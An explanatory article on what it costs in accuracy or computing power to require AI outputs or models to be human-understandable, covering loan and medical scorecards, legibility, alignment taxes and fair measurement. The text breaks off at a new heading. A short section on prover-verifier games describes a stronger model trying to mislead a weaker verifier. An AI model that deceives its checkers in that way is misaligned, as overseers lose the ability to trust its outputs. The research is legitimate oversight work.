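# The Capability Cost of Requiring AI Outputs to Be Human-Understandable

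## What it means to require understandable outputs, and why it can cost capability

People may be unable to follow an artificial intelligence (AI) system's answers or the calculations that produce them. Whoever builds, buys or regulates the system can require outputs, or inner workings, that people can understand. The *capability cost* of this requirement is the performance the builder gives up, or the extra computing power the builder uses, to meet it. Researchers measure it against an *unconstrained baseline*, the best comparable system built without the requirement. The capability cost is close to zero for some kinds of system and substantial for others. People disagree about its size partly because they use "understandable" to mean different things.

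In loan decisions, a model can be understandable with little or no loss of accuracy. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, used about 10,000 anonymised applications for home-equity credit, supplied by the credit-scoring company FICO. Each record holds 23 facts about the applicant, and the task is to predict whether the borrower will fall at least 90 days behind within two years. *Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models* (2022) prints a complete scoring model for FICO's data on one page. It consists of a starting value and 19 yes-or-no conditions, each worth a fixed number of points. One of the facts is an "external risk estimate", where a lower number means a higher risk. An applicant with an estimate of 72 meets two of the four conditions on it (74 or lower, 83 or lower) and gets 0.229 + 0.257 = 0.486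 points towards being classed as a bad risk. With an estimate of 60, the same applicant would meet all four and get 0.807. A person can work out the rest of the score by hand. A somewhat larger readable model by Chen and colleagues got 73.8% of unseen cases right, against 73.2% for XGBoost, a widely used method whose models people can't read.

A mathematical proof from November 2026 is at the opposite extreme from that table. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Volunteers checked it within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that it is correct, but almost nobody can read it. *Human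 Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reported that no paper in ordinary language came with it, and Alpöge wrote that he "can't produce anything readable anyway". The Clay Institute offers a million dollars for the proof but will not pay until mathematicians understand it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). If Alpöge had also required that mathematicians understand the proof, he would have had nothing to release on 20 November, and nobody knows how much longer a readable proof would have taken.

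### Some terms from machine learning

A *model* is a procedure that turns inputs into an output. For example, it might turn 23 facts about a borrower into a risk estimate. *Training* automatically adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit a collection of examples. *Accuracy* is the share of cases the model gets right. To measure it fairly, developers test the model on cases they kept out of training.

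A *neural network* is a model built from layers of simple arithmetic units, with a few hundred to many billions of adjustable numbers. Large networks are the standard example of a *black box*, a model whose workings a person cannot follow even when they can inspect every number in it. A *language model* is a neural network that has been trained on a large amount of text and produces text piece by piece. Developers often train language models further with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes attempts, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. If the rule rewards only correct final answers, this training does not favour answers that people can read.

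### Four requirements that go by one name

The one-page loan score is an *interpretable model*: a person can follow its workings from input to output. People who answer for a decision or have to live with it, such as a loan officer, an auditor, a doctor or the applicant, need this so they can question the calculation and catch a mistyped input before it does harm. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines such models by constraints that differ from field to field. In medicine, the constraint is often that the model fit on an index card. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives an example for breast lesions in patients sent for biopsy. The doctor adds 4 points for an irregular shape, 2 for a spiky margin and 3 if the patient is 60 or older, then subtracts 2 for an oval shape and 5 for a sharply bounded margin. A total of 2 means a 50.0% risk of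 cancer, and 5 or more means 71.4%. The doctor can see that if a lesion's only scored feature is a spiky margin, the estimated risk jumps from 50.0% to 71.4% on the patient's sixtieth birthday, and can judge whether that is plausible.

A *legible output* is one that its intended reader can follow well enough to spot errors. The requirement applies to the model's answer, not to its internal workings. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, compare this requirement to the written opinions that courts publish. A reader can find a gap in a judge's opinion without knowing how the judge's brain works, and can likewise find an error in a language model's solution without understanding how the model works.

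A *checkable solution* is one that a weaker *verifier* (a person or a smaller model) accepts when it is right and rejects when it is wrong, even when the *prover*, the model that writes the solution, tries to mislead. The purpose is to let the verifier rely on a prover that is more capable than it is and that it has no reason to trust. Kirchner and colleagues break this idea into two conditions, where π(x) is the prover's solution to problem x and v = 1 means the verifier accepts it.

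- Completeness: for every problem x, π(x) is correct and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every prover π′ of the same family and every x, if π′(x) is wrong then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Real models meet neither condition perfectly, so in experiments the researchers settle for a high rate of correct, accepted solutions and a low rate of successful deceptions. They also found that a model trained to produce correct, accepted solutions was less accurate than one trained for correctness alone, a loss called the *legibility tax*.

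The Riemann proof shows that a solution can be checkable without being understandable to humans. Two of the programs that checked it have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false proof, which is a very strong form of soundness. Just before the certification, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no human could claim to understand the proof and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. The certification answered the objection about correctness but not the one about understanding.

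*Humanlike behaviour*, called *humanlike play* in games, means choosing the actions that people would be likely to choose. It helps those who act alongside the system, such as a team-mate, a sparring partner or a pedestrian in front of a driverless car, who need to anticipate its next action and have no time to inspect its reasons. A related property, which roboticists call "legibility", is that an onlooker can tell what a robot intends from how it moves. Neither property supplies an explanation. Strong chess players make some moves by feel, and a program that copied those moves would be humanlike but just as hard to explain. Conversely, a move that no human would have considered may have a simple justification once someone points it out.

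### Explanations after the fact

Each of these requirements rules out some systems or outputs, but requiring only an *after-the-fact explanation* rules out none. The developer keeps the black box and adds a separate method to explain its decisions, so accuracy does not suffer. But the explanation may not match how the black box reached the decision. Chen and colleagues describe the notices that can accompany a credit score whose formula is secret. One notice lists the customer's low credit use as a strength, and another lists having fewer than five open accounts as a risk. Without the formula, the customer cannot tell whether to borrow more or less.

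Rudin and colleagues argue that a simple account of a black box cannot match it in every case, because the owner could then discard the black box and use the account instead. They also show how an approximation can mislead outsiders. American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula, to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica built an approximation of COMPAS in which race was an important variable, and concluded that race mattered in COMPAS itself beyond its links with age and criminal history. The approximation does not establish this, and how COMPAS depends on race remains unclear.

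When the stakes are high, Rudin and colleagues want an interpretable model wherever one is possible, while Kirchner and colleagues put correctness above understanding. Considering whether an output can be checked without knowing how the model produced it resolves much of this disagreement. A reader can check a solution to a mathematics problem line by line. But a forecast that a borrower will default cannot be checked this way, because the outcome may not be known for up to two years, and until then the calculation is the only thing to inspect.

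### Why a requirement can cost something

The basic argument takes one line. Let F be the set of all systems a developer could build for a task, and G the subset that meets the requirement. Write R(f) for the error rate of system f on new cases. Then

min R(g) over g in G ≥ min R(f) over f in F,

because the best member of G is also a member of F. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, build their analysis on this inequality. They decline to define interpretability. All they need is a yes-or-no verdict on each candidate model, fixed without looking at the training data. The inequality itself holds whatever the requirement is, so it covers legible outputs and humanlike play as well as readable models.

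This gives the direction of the gap but not its size, which may be zero. Many tasks have a large *Rashomon set*, meaning all the models whose error is within a small margin of the best. A larger set is more likely to include a readable model, and large sets are most common in noisy problems, where the inputs do not determine the right answer.

The inequality also compares the best members of the two sets, and nobody deploys those. A developer deploys whatever training finds with the data at hand. Call the extra error of the trained model, over and above the best in its set, E(F) or E(G). The measured cost is then

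[min R over G − min R over F] − [E(F) − E(G)].

The first bracket can never be negative. The second is often positive, because a larger set offers more ways to fit chance patterns in the training examples. In an invented example, the best model in F errs on 20% of cases and the best in G on 22%. But with few training examples, training produces a model with 27% error in F and one with 24% in G, so the requirement reduces error by three percentage points.

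For example, Chen and colleagues' model for the loan data is essentially a small two-layer neural network with most of the connections removed and a rule that worse credit facts may never lower the predicted risk. An ordinary two-layer network without either restriction reached 73.1% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for the restricted model. That difference is well within the two-point spread between test splits, so the restrictions probably left accuracy about the same rather than improving it.

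Such a result may change with more data. For standard classes of model, statistical theory puts an upper bound on the extra error that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so four times the data halves the bound. As data accumulate, the second bracket shrinks toward zero and the measured cost approaches the true gap between the best members of each class. A lender with 50 million loan records therefore can't assume that a cost of zero measured on 10,000 still holds, and would have to measure again.

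Training can also miss the best member because it searches poorly. Rudin and colleagues compare two decision trees (flow charts of yes-or-no questions) on a classic test problem. CART, a standard method from the 1980s, picks one question at a time and never goes back to fix a bad choice. Its tree had 16 end points and 69.4% test accuracy. A newer method that searches for the best tree overall needed only 9 end points and reached 73.2%. Anyone who judged readable trees by CART's result would have blamed readability for a fault in the search. People can make the same mistake with scores that use whole-number points. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model with weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Plain rounding turns these into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which removes half the variables. Their method tries multiplying the weights by many different numbers before rounding, and finishes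 within minutes.

Requiring a readable form can make a good model too hard to find, even when a readable model with identical accuracy exists. Dziugaite and colleagues consider rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)", with three alternatives that can each include any number of conditions. Unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false, no fast method can always find a good rule of this form, even when the data follow one exactly. Multiplying the rule out gives a long chain with the same meaning, "(A or C or E) and (A or C or F) and …", and there is a fast method for learning such chains. But with 100 yes-or-no inputs, that method must consider about eight million possible links, and the chain it produces may be far too long for anyone to read.

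The last reason that requiring readability may not reduce capability, and may even increase it, is that it can improve the data, which the formula treats as fixed. Rudin and colleagues say that people who build a readable model invariably discover problems in the data, and that fixing them delays the system but improves it. Readability also helps after deployment. COMPAS can require more than 130 inputs, and typing errors in them have affected outcomes. A model with five inputs leaves less to mistype and makes an odd entry easier to see. Rudin and colleagues therefore call the choice between accuracy and interpretability a false one in general. That claim is stronger than their evidence on this point, which consists of cases and experience. A benchmark with a fixed data set cannot detect the benefit of better data, so it is hard to say how large that benefit usually is.

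### Three kinds of tax

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, separated these effects by the kind of cost they impose in his 2022 essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. An *alignment tax* is any additional cost of aligning an AI system, which roughly means making the system do what people intend.

A *performance tax* is a drop in capability compared with an unaligned baseline, expressed as a lower score or as the extra computing needed at the time of use to recover that score. A *development tax* is the researchers' time, training compute and payment for human feedback that alignment work requires. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay before the system is ready. Leike guessed that alignment work on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, came to between 5% and 20% of the development cost of GPT-3, the model underneath it. The process took about nine months the first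 time and about three once the tools existed. The performance tax was negative for most uses, since most customers preferred InstructGPT to untuned models of similar size.

The capability cost of understandability is the performance tax plus any part of the development tax that consists of computing power. It excludes people's time, such as the weeks a bank's staff spend cleaning records for a readable model or the months mathematicians may need to make sense of 17 million lines of Lean. Anyone deciding whether to impose a requirement has to account for that time as well.

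How much tax is tolerable depends on how the system is used. Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to a rival's model. He thought an AI system that does alignment research and has no competitors could be acceptable even if it were ten or a hundred times as expensive to run.

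## Measuring the cost fairly

A developer needs an accurate measure of the loss in performance to decide whether it is tolerable. Measuring it requires comparing two systems, and many choices in the comparison can raise or lower the result. Suppose a bank wants a model that predicts which borrowers will default and that its loan officers can understand.

### The reader and the test

The bank first decides who has to understand the model and what they must do to show it, because a team that picks the test after building its model can pick one that the model passes. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, compares this decision to designing a chart, which has to suit a particular audience and the problem they want to solve. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*,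 want people to write down the goal before any analysis, and note that many still don't.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used three kinds of task. In *simulation*, readers get the inputs and the explanation and work out what the system will recommend. In *verification*, they also get a recommendation and judge whether it fits the explanation. In a *counterfactual* task, one input changes and they judge whether this affects the correctness of the recommendation. The questions were about meals and medicines for aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. These tasks are cheap to run and have right answers, but none of them requires the reader to notice that the model itself is wrong, which is what a loan officer most needs to do.

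A presentation that helps people predict a model's output can also make them worse at catching its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone who had a model saw the same predictions, but the model was presented with either two inputs or eight, and with its formula visible or hidden. People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But in the first experiment, people who saw a formula were worse at correcting the model when it badly overpriced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The likely cause is information overload, since the difference nearly vanished when a note on the screen pointed out the odd apartments. If the bank tested only how well its officers predict a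 model's output, it could approve a model that makes them worse at catching errors. It should also plant errors in some applications and count how many the officers find.

Officers would catch some of those errors without any model to read, so the score has to be a difference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

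P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation),

and gives a second version that counts errors fixed.

The bank's test also needs a time limit. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), a forerunner of the alien experiments, more complex explanations slowed readers down and annoyed them but barely changed how often they were right. With unlimited time, officers might pass the test on a model that would take too long to use at work. The bank will underestimate how much capability the requirement sacrifices if the test is easier than the job, and overestimate it if the test is harder.

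### The unconstrained baseline

The bank now needs the best model it could have had without the requirement. The easiest option is to copy a figure from a published paper, but this is risky. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) collected results from 885 peer-reviewed papers on predictions about networks, such as molecules. In 67.1% of them, the result given for at least one method was significantly worse than an earlier paper had reported for the same method. In 38.5% of cases, the better figure closed at least half of the gap to the best known result. The 67.1% may be somewhat too high, because the automated collection can mix results from incompatible tests. But the problem was less common on a group of data sets with a maintained public leaderboard, which suggests that many researchers hadn't looked up the better figure.

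A weak baseline hides how much performance is lost by requiring a readable model, and anyone promoting such a model has a motive not to look for a stronger baseline. It is safer to run a strong automatic system on the bank's own data. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for predictions from tables, uses AutoGluon for this purpose, a system that tries and combines many kinds of model. AutoGluon gets four hours per data set, to represent what a practitioner could easily achieve. Some models beat it, so the bank should treat AutoGluon's score as the minimum for a baseline.

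Using the bank's present system as the baseline shows whether switching would be an improvement, but not how much predictive skill is lost by requiring readability, because the present system may be far from the best available. A trivial rule, such as predicting that everybody repays, is also worth including because it shows how much predictive skill there is to lose. Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research*, recommend a simple baseline in every experiment.

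### Equal data, tuning and computing power

Both models should use the same training cases, inputs and test cases. A shared data set name does not guarantee this. Erickson and colleagues went through 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and often found that data sets with the same name had different inputs, or even a different quantity to predict.

Pretrained components are harder to equalise. Some models for tables have already learned from other data before they see the bank's, and Erickson and colleagues found that these outperformed the rest on small data sets, even without tuning. If the bank compares one of them with a scorecard built from scratch, the gap combines the effect of requiring readability with the benefit of pretraining. A careful report therefore gives two figures. The first compares models that share the same pretrained component, which isolates the performance lost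 to readability. The second compares the best model of each kind, which shows how much performance the bank would actually give up. If nobody knows how to build pretraining into a scorecard, that second loss is real for now.

*Tuning* means trying out the settings that developers fix before training, such as how large a model may grow. It can matter more than the choice of method. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites an experiment in which tuning just three settings let a plain baseline beat several specialised methods. An advocate of readable models can leave the black box untuned, which hides the loss of capability, and an advocate of black boxes can run the readable model on its default settings, which exaggerates the loss. Eimer and colleagues want every method, including baselines, to get the same tuning budget. Erickson and colleagues tried most of their models with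 the default settings and 200 randomly chosen combinations. The same number of trials may still take very different amounts of time, because a search for the best possible decision tree can be slow, so the bank should report both the trials and the hours.

Averaging several tuned versions of a model, called *ensembling*, can change which method ranks first. In *TabArena*, a tree-based method called CatBoost ranked first after ordinary tuning, but three other methods overtook it with ensembling. The average of twenty different scorecards is usually too long for a loan officer to follow. The bank should therefore let the baseline use ensembling even though the scorecard can't, and count the difference as part of the capability lost by requiring a scorecard.

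A comparison should also specify a unit for computing power. Eimer and colleagues list elapsed time, processor time and the number of arithmetic operations. Elapsed time understates the computation used by a system that spreads its work over many machines, while processor time leaves out time spent waiting for files. A readable system that matches the baseline's accuracy only by running ten times as long has a capability cost that a table of accuracies alone won't show.

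### The whole trade-off curve

A single readable model gives only one point on the trade-off curve. Suppose the bank's baseline gets 94% of cases right, and the bank builds scorecards of four sizes (all figures invented):

| Conditions on the scorecard | Accuracy | Planted errors that officers catch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88.0% | 86% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 84% |
| 20 | 92.0% | 81% |
| 40 | 93.5% | 55% |

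If officers must catch at least 80% of the errors, the largest acceptable scorecard has 20 conditions, and accuracy falls by 2 points. If catching 50% is enough, accuracy falls by half a point. A brochure could mislead readers without saying anything false by quoting the accuracy of the 40-condition card next to a picture of the 5-condition card.

Molnar and colleagues suggest building such a curve by starting with a short linear formula, then adding curved effects and combinations of inputs step by step. They would accept the more complex model only if its gain is statistically significant and large enough to matter.

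The bank can't test its officers on every candidate model, because training may go through thousands. Developers instead use a *proxy*, something a computer can count, such as the number of questions in a decision tree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, 2026) uses such counts only within one family of models, because nobody knows how many questions in a tree equal one term in a formula.

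Even within one family of models, size can be a misleading measure of understandability. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) compares two trees that imitate a neural network for classifying mushrooms. One tests only whether the mushroom has no odour, so the reader learns almost nothing about the network from it. The other applies about six tests on average and shows which features lead to which answer. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), the depth of a hidden decision-tree rule also did not fully capture how hard the rule was for AI agents to work out, probably because a one-input rule can imitate some trees much better than others of the same depth.

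In experiments in 2018, Lage and colleagues found that newly defined concepts affected readers more than repeated conditions did. Naming a recurring combination of conditions slowed people down, although the researchers had expected it to save time. The measured cost is too high if the proxy makes a model seem harder to understand than it is, because the bank then rejects an accurate scorecard that its officers could have used, and too low if the proxy makes the model seem easier.

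### Repeated runs and uncertainty

Accuracy varies with which cases are in the test set and with random choices in training. Erickson and colleagues split each data set into training and test cases repeatedly, with more repeats for small data sets, where chance matters more. They recalculate the results on random resamples to get a range for each score.

Suppose the bank measures 94% and 92% on separate sets of 1,000 test cases. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a gain of about 0.2 points to a loss of about 4.2. The difference is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that readability leaves accuracy unchanged, because a 4-point loss also fits the data. With 10,000 cases each, the interval shrinks to a loss of about 1.3 to 2.7 points. Testing both models on the same cases usually narrows it further. The bank should decide what loss it would accept before testing,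 then check whether the interval rules out a larger one.

Tuning adds another error if developers choose settings by their score on the test cases, which *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* describes as common practice. If 30 settings were all 92% accurate in the long run and their errors on 1,000 test cases were unrelated, the luckiest would score nearly 94%. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore checks whether a reported gain from tuning has the right sign. The side that tries more settings benefits more, which is another reason for equal budgets. Developers can avoid this error by choosing settings on one set of cases and reporting the score on another, previously unused set.

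### Confirming that people understand

The last step is to test the chosen model with its readers, which few researchers do. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith et al., 2025) identified 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which only 128 included a human study.

A plausible proxy for understandability can fail with professional users. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The reviewers saw a model's score, in most cases with a chart of how much each input had contributed to it. The researchers compared eight ways of calculating these contributions. None made decisions reliably more accurate, though several made the reviewers more confident. The standard computed measures of explanation quality did not predict which explanations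 people would find clear. Explanations that concentrated on fewer inputs, which developers assume are easier to understand, were associated with lower confidence. All of these explanations were produced after the fact, so the result does not show that size is a useless proxy for how understandable scorecards are.

Some proxies do work. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces computed measures of how easily people can recognise what a part of a neural network responds to, and these correlated above 0.74 with people's judgements. The bank could check its own proxy in the same way, by testing officers on a dozen scorecards before relying on a count for the rest.

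Asking people whether they understand and using a language model in place of a human reader are both easier than testing people's understanding, but they are weaker substitutes than they look. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) describes a study in which people found a black box just as explainable as a linear formula or a decision tree. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), most researchers now use a language model to score explanations of a network's parts, and on some tests a smaller scoring model gives lower scores. The score therefore depends partly on the scoring model's ability, and that model may follow explanations that a loan officer can't.

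### Units and conversions

Suppose the bank settles on the 20-condition scorecard, with 92% accuracy against 94%. These invented figures support several descriptions of the same loss:

- Accuracy falls by 2 percentage points.
- The scorecard keeps 98% of the baseline's accuracy (92/94).
- Errors rise by a third, from 6% to 8% of cases. On 100,000 applications that is 2,000 more mistakes.
- If 90% of borrowers repay, predicting that everybody repays is already 90% accurate. The baseline adds 4 points to that and the scorecard adds 2, so half of the useful skill is gone.

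A seller will prefer the second description and a critic the fourth. The number of extra errors is usually the most helpful for making a decision, especially if the bank counts bad loans granted separately from good loans refused.

To express the loss as computing power, the bank needs to know how error falls as computing power grows. Suppose error is proportional to C^(−0.1), where C is the computing power. To get from 8% error back to 6%, the bank must multiply C by

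(8/6)^(1/0.1) = (4/3)^10 ≈ 18.

A loss that sounds small in points can thus take a lot of computing power to recover. The multiplier depends heavily on the exponent, and is about 4 with an exponent of −0.2 and about 315 with −0.05. It also depends on whether more computing power can keep removing errors. If 5% of the cases were impossible for any model to predict, only the error above that floor would shrink, from 3 points to 1, and the multiplier would be 3^10, or about 59,000. A multiplier therefore means little unless its exponent and assumed floor are reported with it.

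Games use *Elo* ratings. If a player's rating is D points below the opponent's, the expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. A gap of 100 points gives about 0.36, and one of 400 points about 0.09. Erickson and colleagues rate models for tables on the same scale, treating each data set as a match. An Elo gap there tells the reader how often one model beats another but not by how much, so a model that is slightly worse on every data set can have a terrible rating.

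### When a person and the system decide together

These measures assess the model alone, which is right when its output is used directly. If a loan officer makes the final decision, the bank cares about how accurate the officer and model are together. The capability cost is then the officer's performance with the black box minus the officer's performance with the readable model. The same applies to a chess program that shares a game with a weaker partner.

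A better model doesn't necessarily make a better human-AI team. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Teams outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are weak evidence about any particular bank. Their 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found the same pattern. In that analysis, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), teams beat their better member by 0.46 standard deviations when that was the person, and fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI.

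People often misjudge when to trust the system. If a readable model helps them judge better, it could score 2 points lower on its own and still improve the team's performance. The evidence that explanations help in this way is mixed, so evaluators should measure the benefit before counting on it. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people alone in experiments where the AI gave an explanation, but those experiments may have differed in other ways. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations did not reliably improve teams whose members were about equally accurate. The fraud reviewers' accuracy did not improve either.

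The bank should also test the black box alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a task in which the AI alone was 73% accurate, the person alone 55%, and the two together 69%. If a readable model raised the team's accuracy to 71%, the team would do 2 points better than it did with the black box, but 2 points worse than the black box alone. The first comparison is the relevant one if the law or the bank's own policy requires a human decision. Otherwise the second is, and part of the loss comes from keeping a person in the process.

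The test cases must include some on which the system is wrong, because an average over mostly easy cases would hide how much its errors mislead people. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them incorrect suggestions.

### Checking a claim of "no trade-off"

1. Who had to understand the system, and what did they have to do to show it?
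2. Is the baseline the best result anyone has had on this data, or only the best in the paper?
3. Did both sides get the same data, pretrained components, tuning budget and computing power?
4. Do the accuracy figure and the evidence of readability come from the same model?
5. Does the uncertainty interval rule out a loss that would matter?
6. Does the loss still look small when you count errors instead of accuracy?
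7. Did people take a test, or did someone count the parts of the model?
8. If a person makes the final decision, did anyone test the person and the system together?

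## Predictions from tables: readable models against black boxes

Researchers have most often used tables to measure the accuracy lost by requiring readable models. Each row of a table is a case (a borrower, a patient, an hour of bike rentals), and each column holds one fact about it. The best-known claim about this loss comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019), she called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off.

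Her claim, which others have turned into a broader slogan, applies only to tables whose columns mean something to a person, after an analyst has prepared the data. On such tables, she wrote, complex methods often do not perform significantly better than much simpler ones. She accepted that some field might need a complete black box, but she had not found one in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance.

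In one of her examples from that work, three rules that use only a person's age and number of past crimes predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool whose workings are secret. In New York City, she helped predict electricity grid failures from records that included free-text trouble tickets and cable accounts from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading a model, finding faults in the data and reprocessing it, and the most accurate predictors were small models with meaningful inputs.

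Examples chosen by an advocate can't establish how often readable models match black boxes in accuracy. Rudin and colleagues later made the broader claim that most algorithms tend to be about equally accurate on tables. Testing this claim requires many tables, strong black boxes and good readable models. Rudin objected to comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018.

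### How the readable models work

A *generalized additive model* (GAM) gives each column its own curve, reads one number off each curve and adds them up:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

Here y is the outcome, E[y] is its expected value for this case, β₀ is a starting value and fᵢ is the curve for column i. The function g puts the prediction on a scale where contributions can be added. For a quantity such as bike rentals, g leaves the prediction unchanged. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, g is usually log(p/(1 − p)), so a total of 0 means a 50% chance and a total of 2 means 88%. The one-page loan score is a model of this kind whose curves are step functions.

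A doctor can look at the curve for age and see what age does to the estimated risk, whatever the other columns contain. This is also the weakness of the method, because in reality the effect of one column often depends on another. The pairwise version, called GA²M, adds terms that depend on two columns at once:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The second sum covers only the pairs that the developer or the training method selects. Software usually draws each pair as a heat map.

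An *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) is a popular way of learning these curves. It starts with flat curves and cycles through the columns many times. At each column, it fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors using only that column, then adds the result to the column's curve. Since each tree uses one column, all the trees for that column add up to one curve, which can include sudden jumps. To choose pairs of columns, the EBM ranks them by how much each pair would reduce the remaining errors. XGBoost, the black box in most of these comparisons, also adds up many small trees fitted to remaining errors. But each of its trees can mix several columns, so nobody can separate the total into one curve per column.

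*Optimised sparse trees* are flow charts with few end points. The training method looks for the tree with the lowest value of

(number of errors) + τ × (number of end points),

where τ is the price of an extra end point. With τ = 10, another question has to correct more than 10 training cases to earn its place. Because an exact search can be slow, newer methods settle for a tree that is close to the best, as Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*.

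### Comparisons across many tables

The broadest direct test of additive models is *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* by Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024). They compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 tables, and tuned both sides extensively over 68,500 model runs. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tables, which is good evidence against the view that only black boxes can be accurate. However, this conclusion means only that readable models do not always lose, so they may still have lost on some of the 20 tables.

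Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2024) found a small loss in intensive care. In *Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care*, they predicted deaths and lengths of stay from a public set of patient records. They measured performance by the *area under the curve* (AUC). For deaths, this is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing would score 50%. The readable additive models scored 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points below the best black boxes, which means they would put 2 to 9 more of every 1,000 such pairs in the wrong order. The loss stayed in this range for models that used only 2.2% of the available patient data, which makes them far easier to check. Hegselmann (2022) reported no loss when predicting which patients would return to intensive care within three days.

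A single tree is a flow chart that fits on a page and, as one would expect, it does worse than additive models on some tables. Heile and colleagues list the accuracy of a sparse tree and of XGBoost on 17 tables. The tree was slightly ahead on one table, less than 1 percentage point behind on five, between 1 and 2 points behind on another five, and more than 2 points behind on the other six. The largest gap was 6.6 points. On FICO's loan data, the tree got 70.5% right, against 71.2% for XGBoost.

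A study of bicycle traffic does report a trade-off between readability and accuracy. In *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024) predicted daily bicycle counts in four cities from the weather, public holidays, lockdowns and temporary bike lanes. They ranked their models from most to least readable, first by type and then, within each type, by the number of adjustable values. Among the readable types, the less readable models tended to fit better, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Among the black boxes, the correlation was −0.05, or 0.2 when they counted only tuned models.

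The result conflicts less with Rudin's claim than it appears to. For each type, Obster and colleagues deliberately built one version with few adjustable values and one with many. A correlation among readable models therefore shows mostly that very small ones fit worse than larger ones. This describes the slope of the trade-off curve at its readable end, not the gap between the best readable model and the best black box. The result also covers only bicycles in four cities, as Obster and colleagues point out.

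Billa used 216 tables, far more than any of these researchers, but compared 16 readable methods only with one another. Without a black box for reference, the comparison can't show how much accuracy is lost by requiring a readable model, but it can show which readable models are the best ones to compare with black boxes. On the 137 tables where the task was to predict a quantity, EBMs and *symbolic regression*, a search for a formula that fits the data, did best, and linear models came last. Using linear regression to represent readable models in general would therefore overestimate the loss of accuracy. On the 79 tables with a yes-or-no outcome, EBMs had a slight lead and most of the other methods' results overlapped, so the choice of readable model matters less there.

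Billa also reports an "interpretability tax", which refers to extra training time, not lost accuracy. Methods that search for small models take significantly longer to train than standard ones. The extra time applies to each training run and not to each prediction, so it would rarely matter to a bank that retrains its scorecard once a year.

### A table where pairs matter and one where they don't

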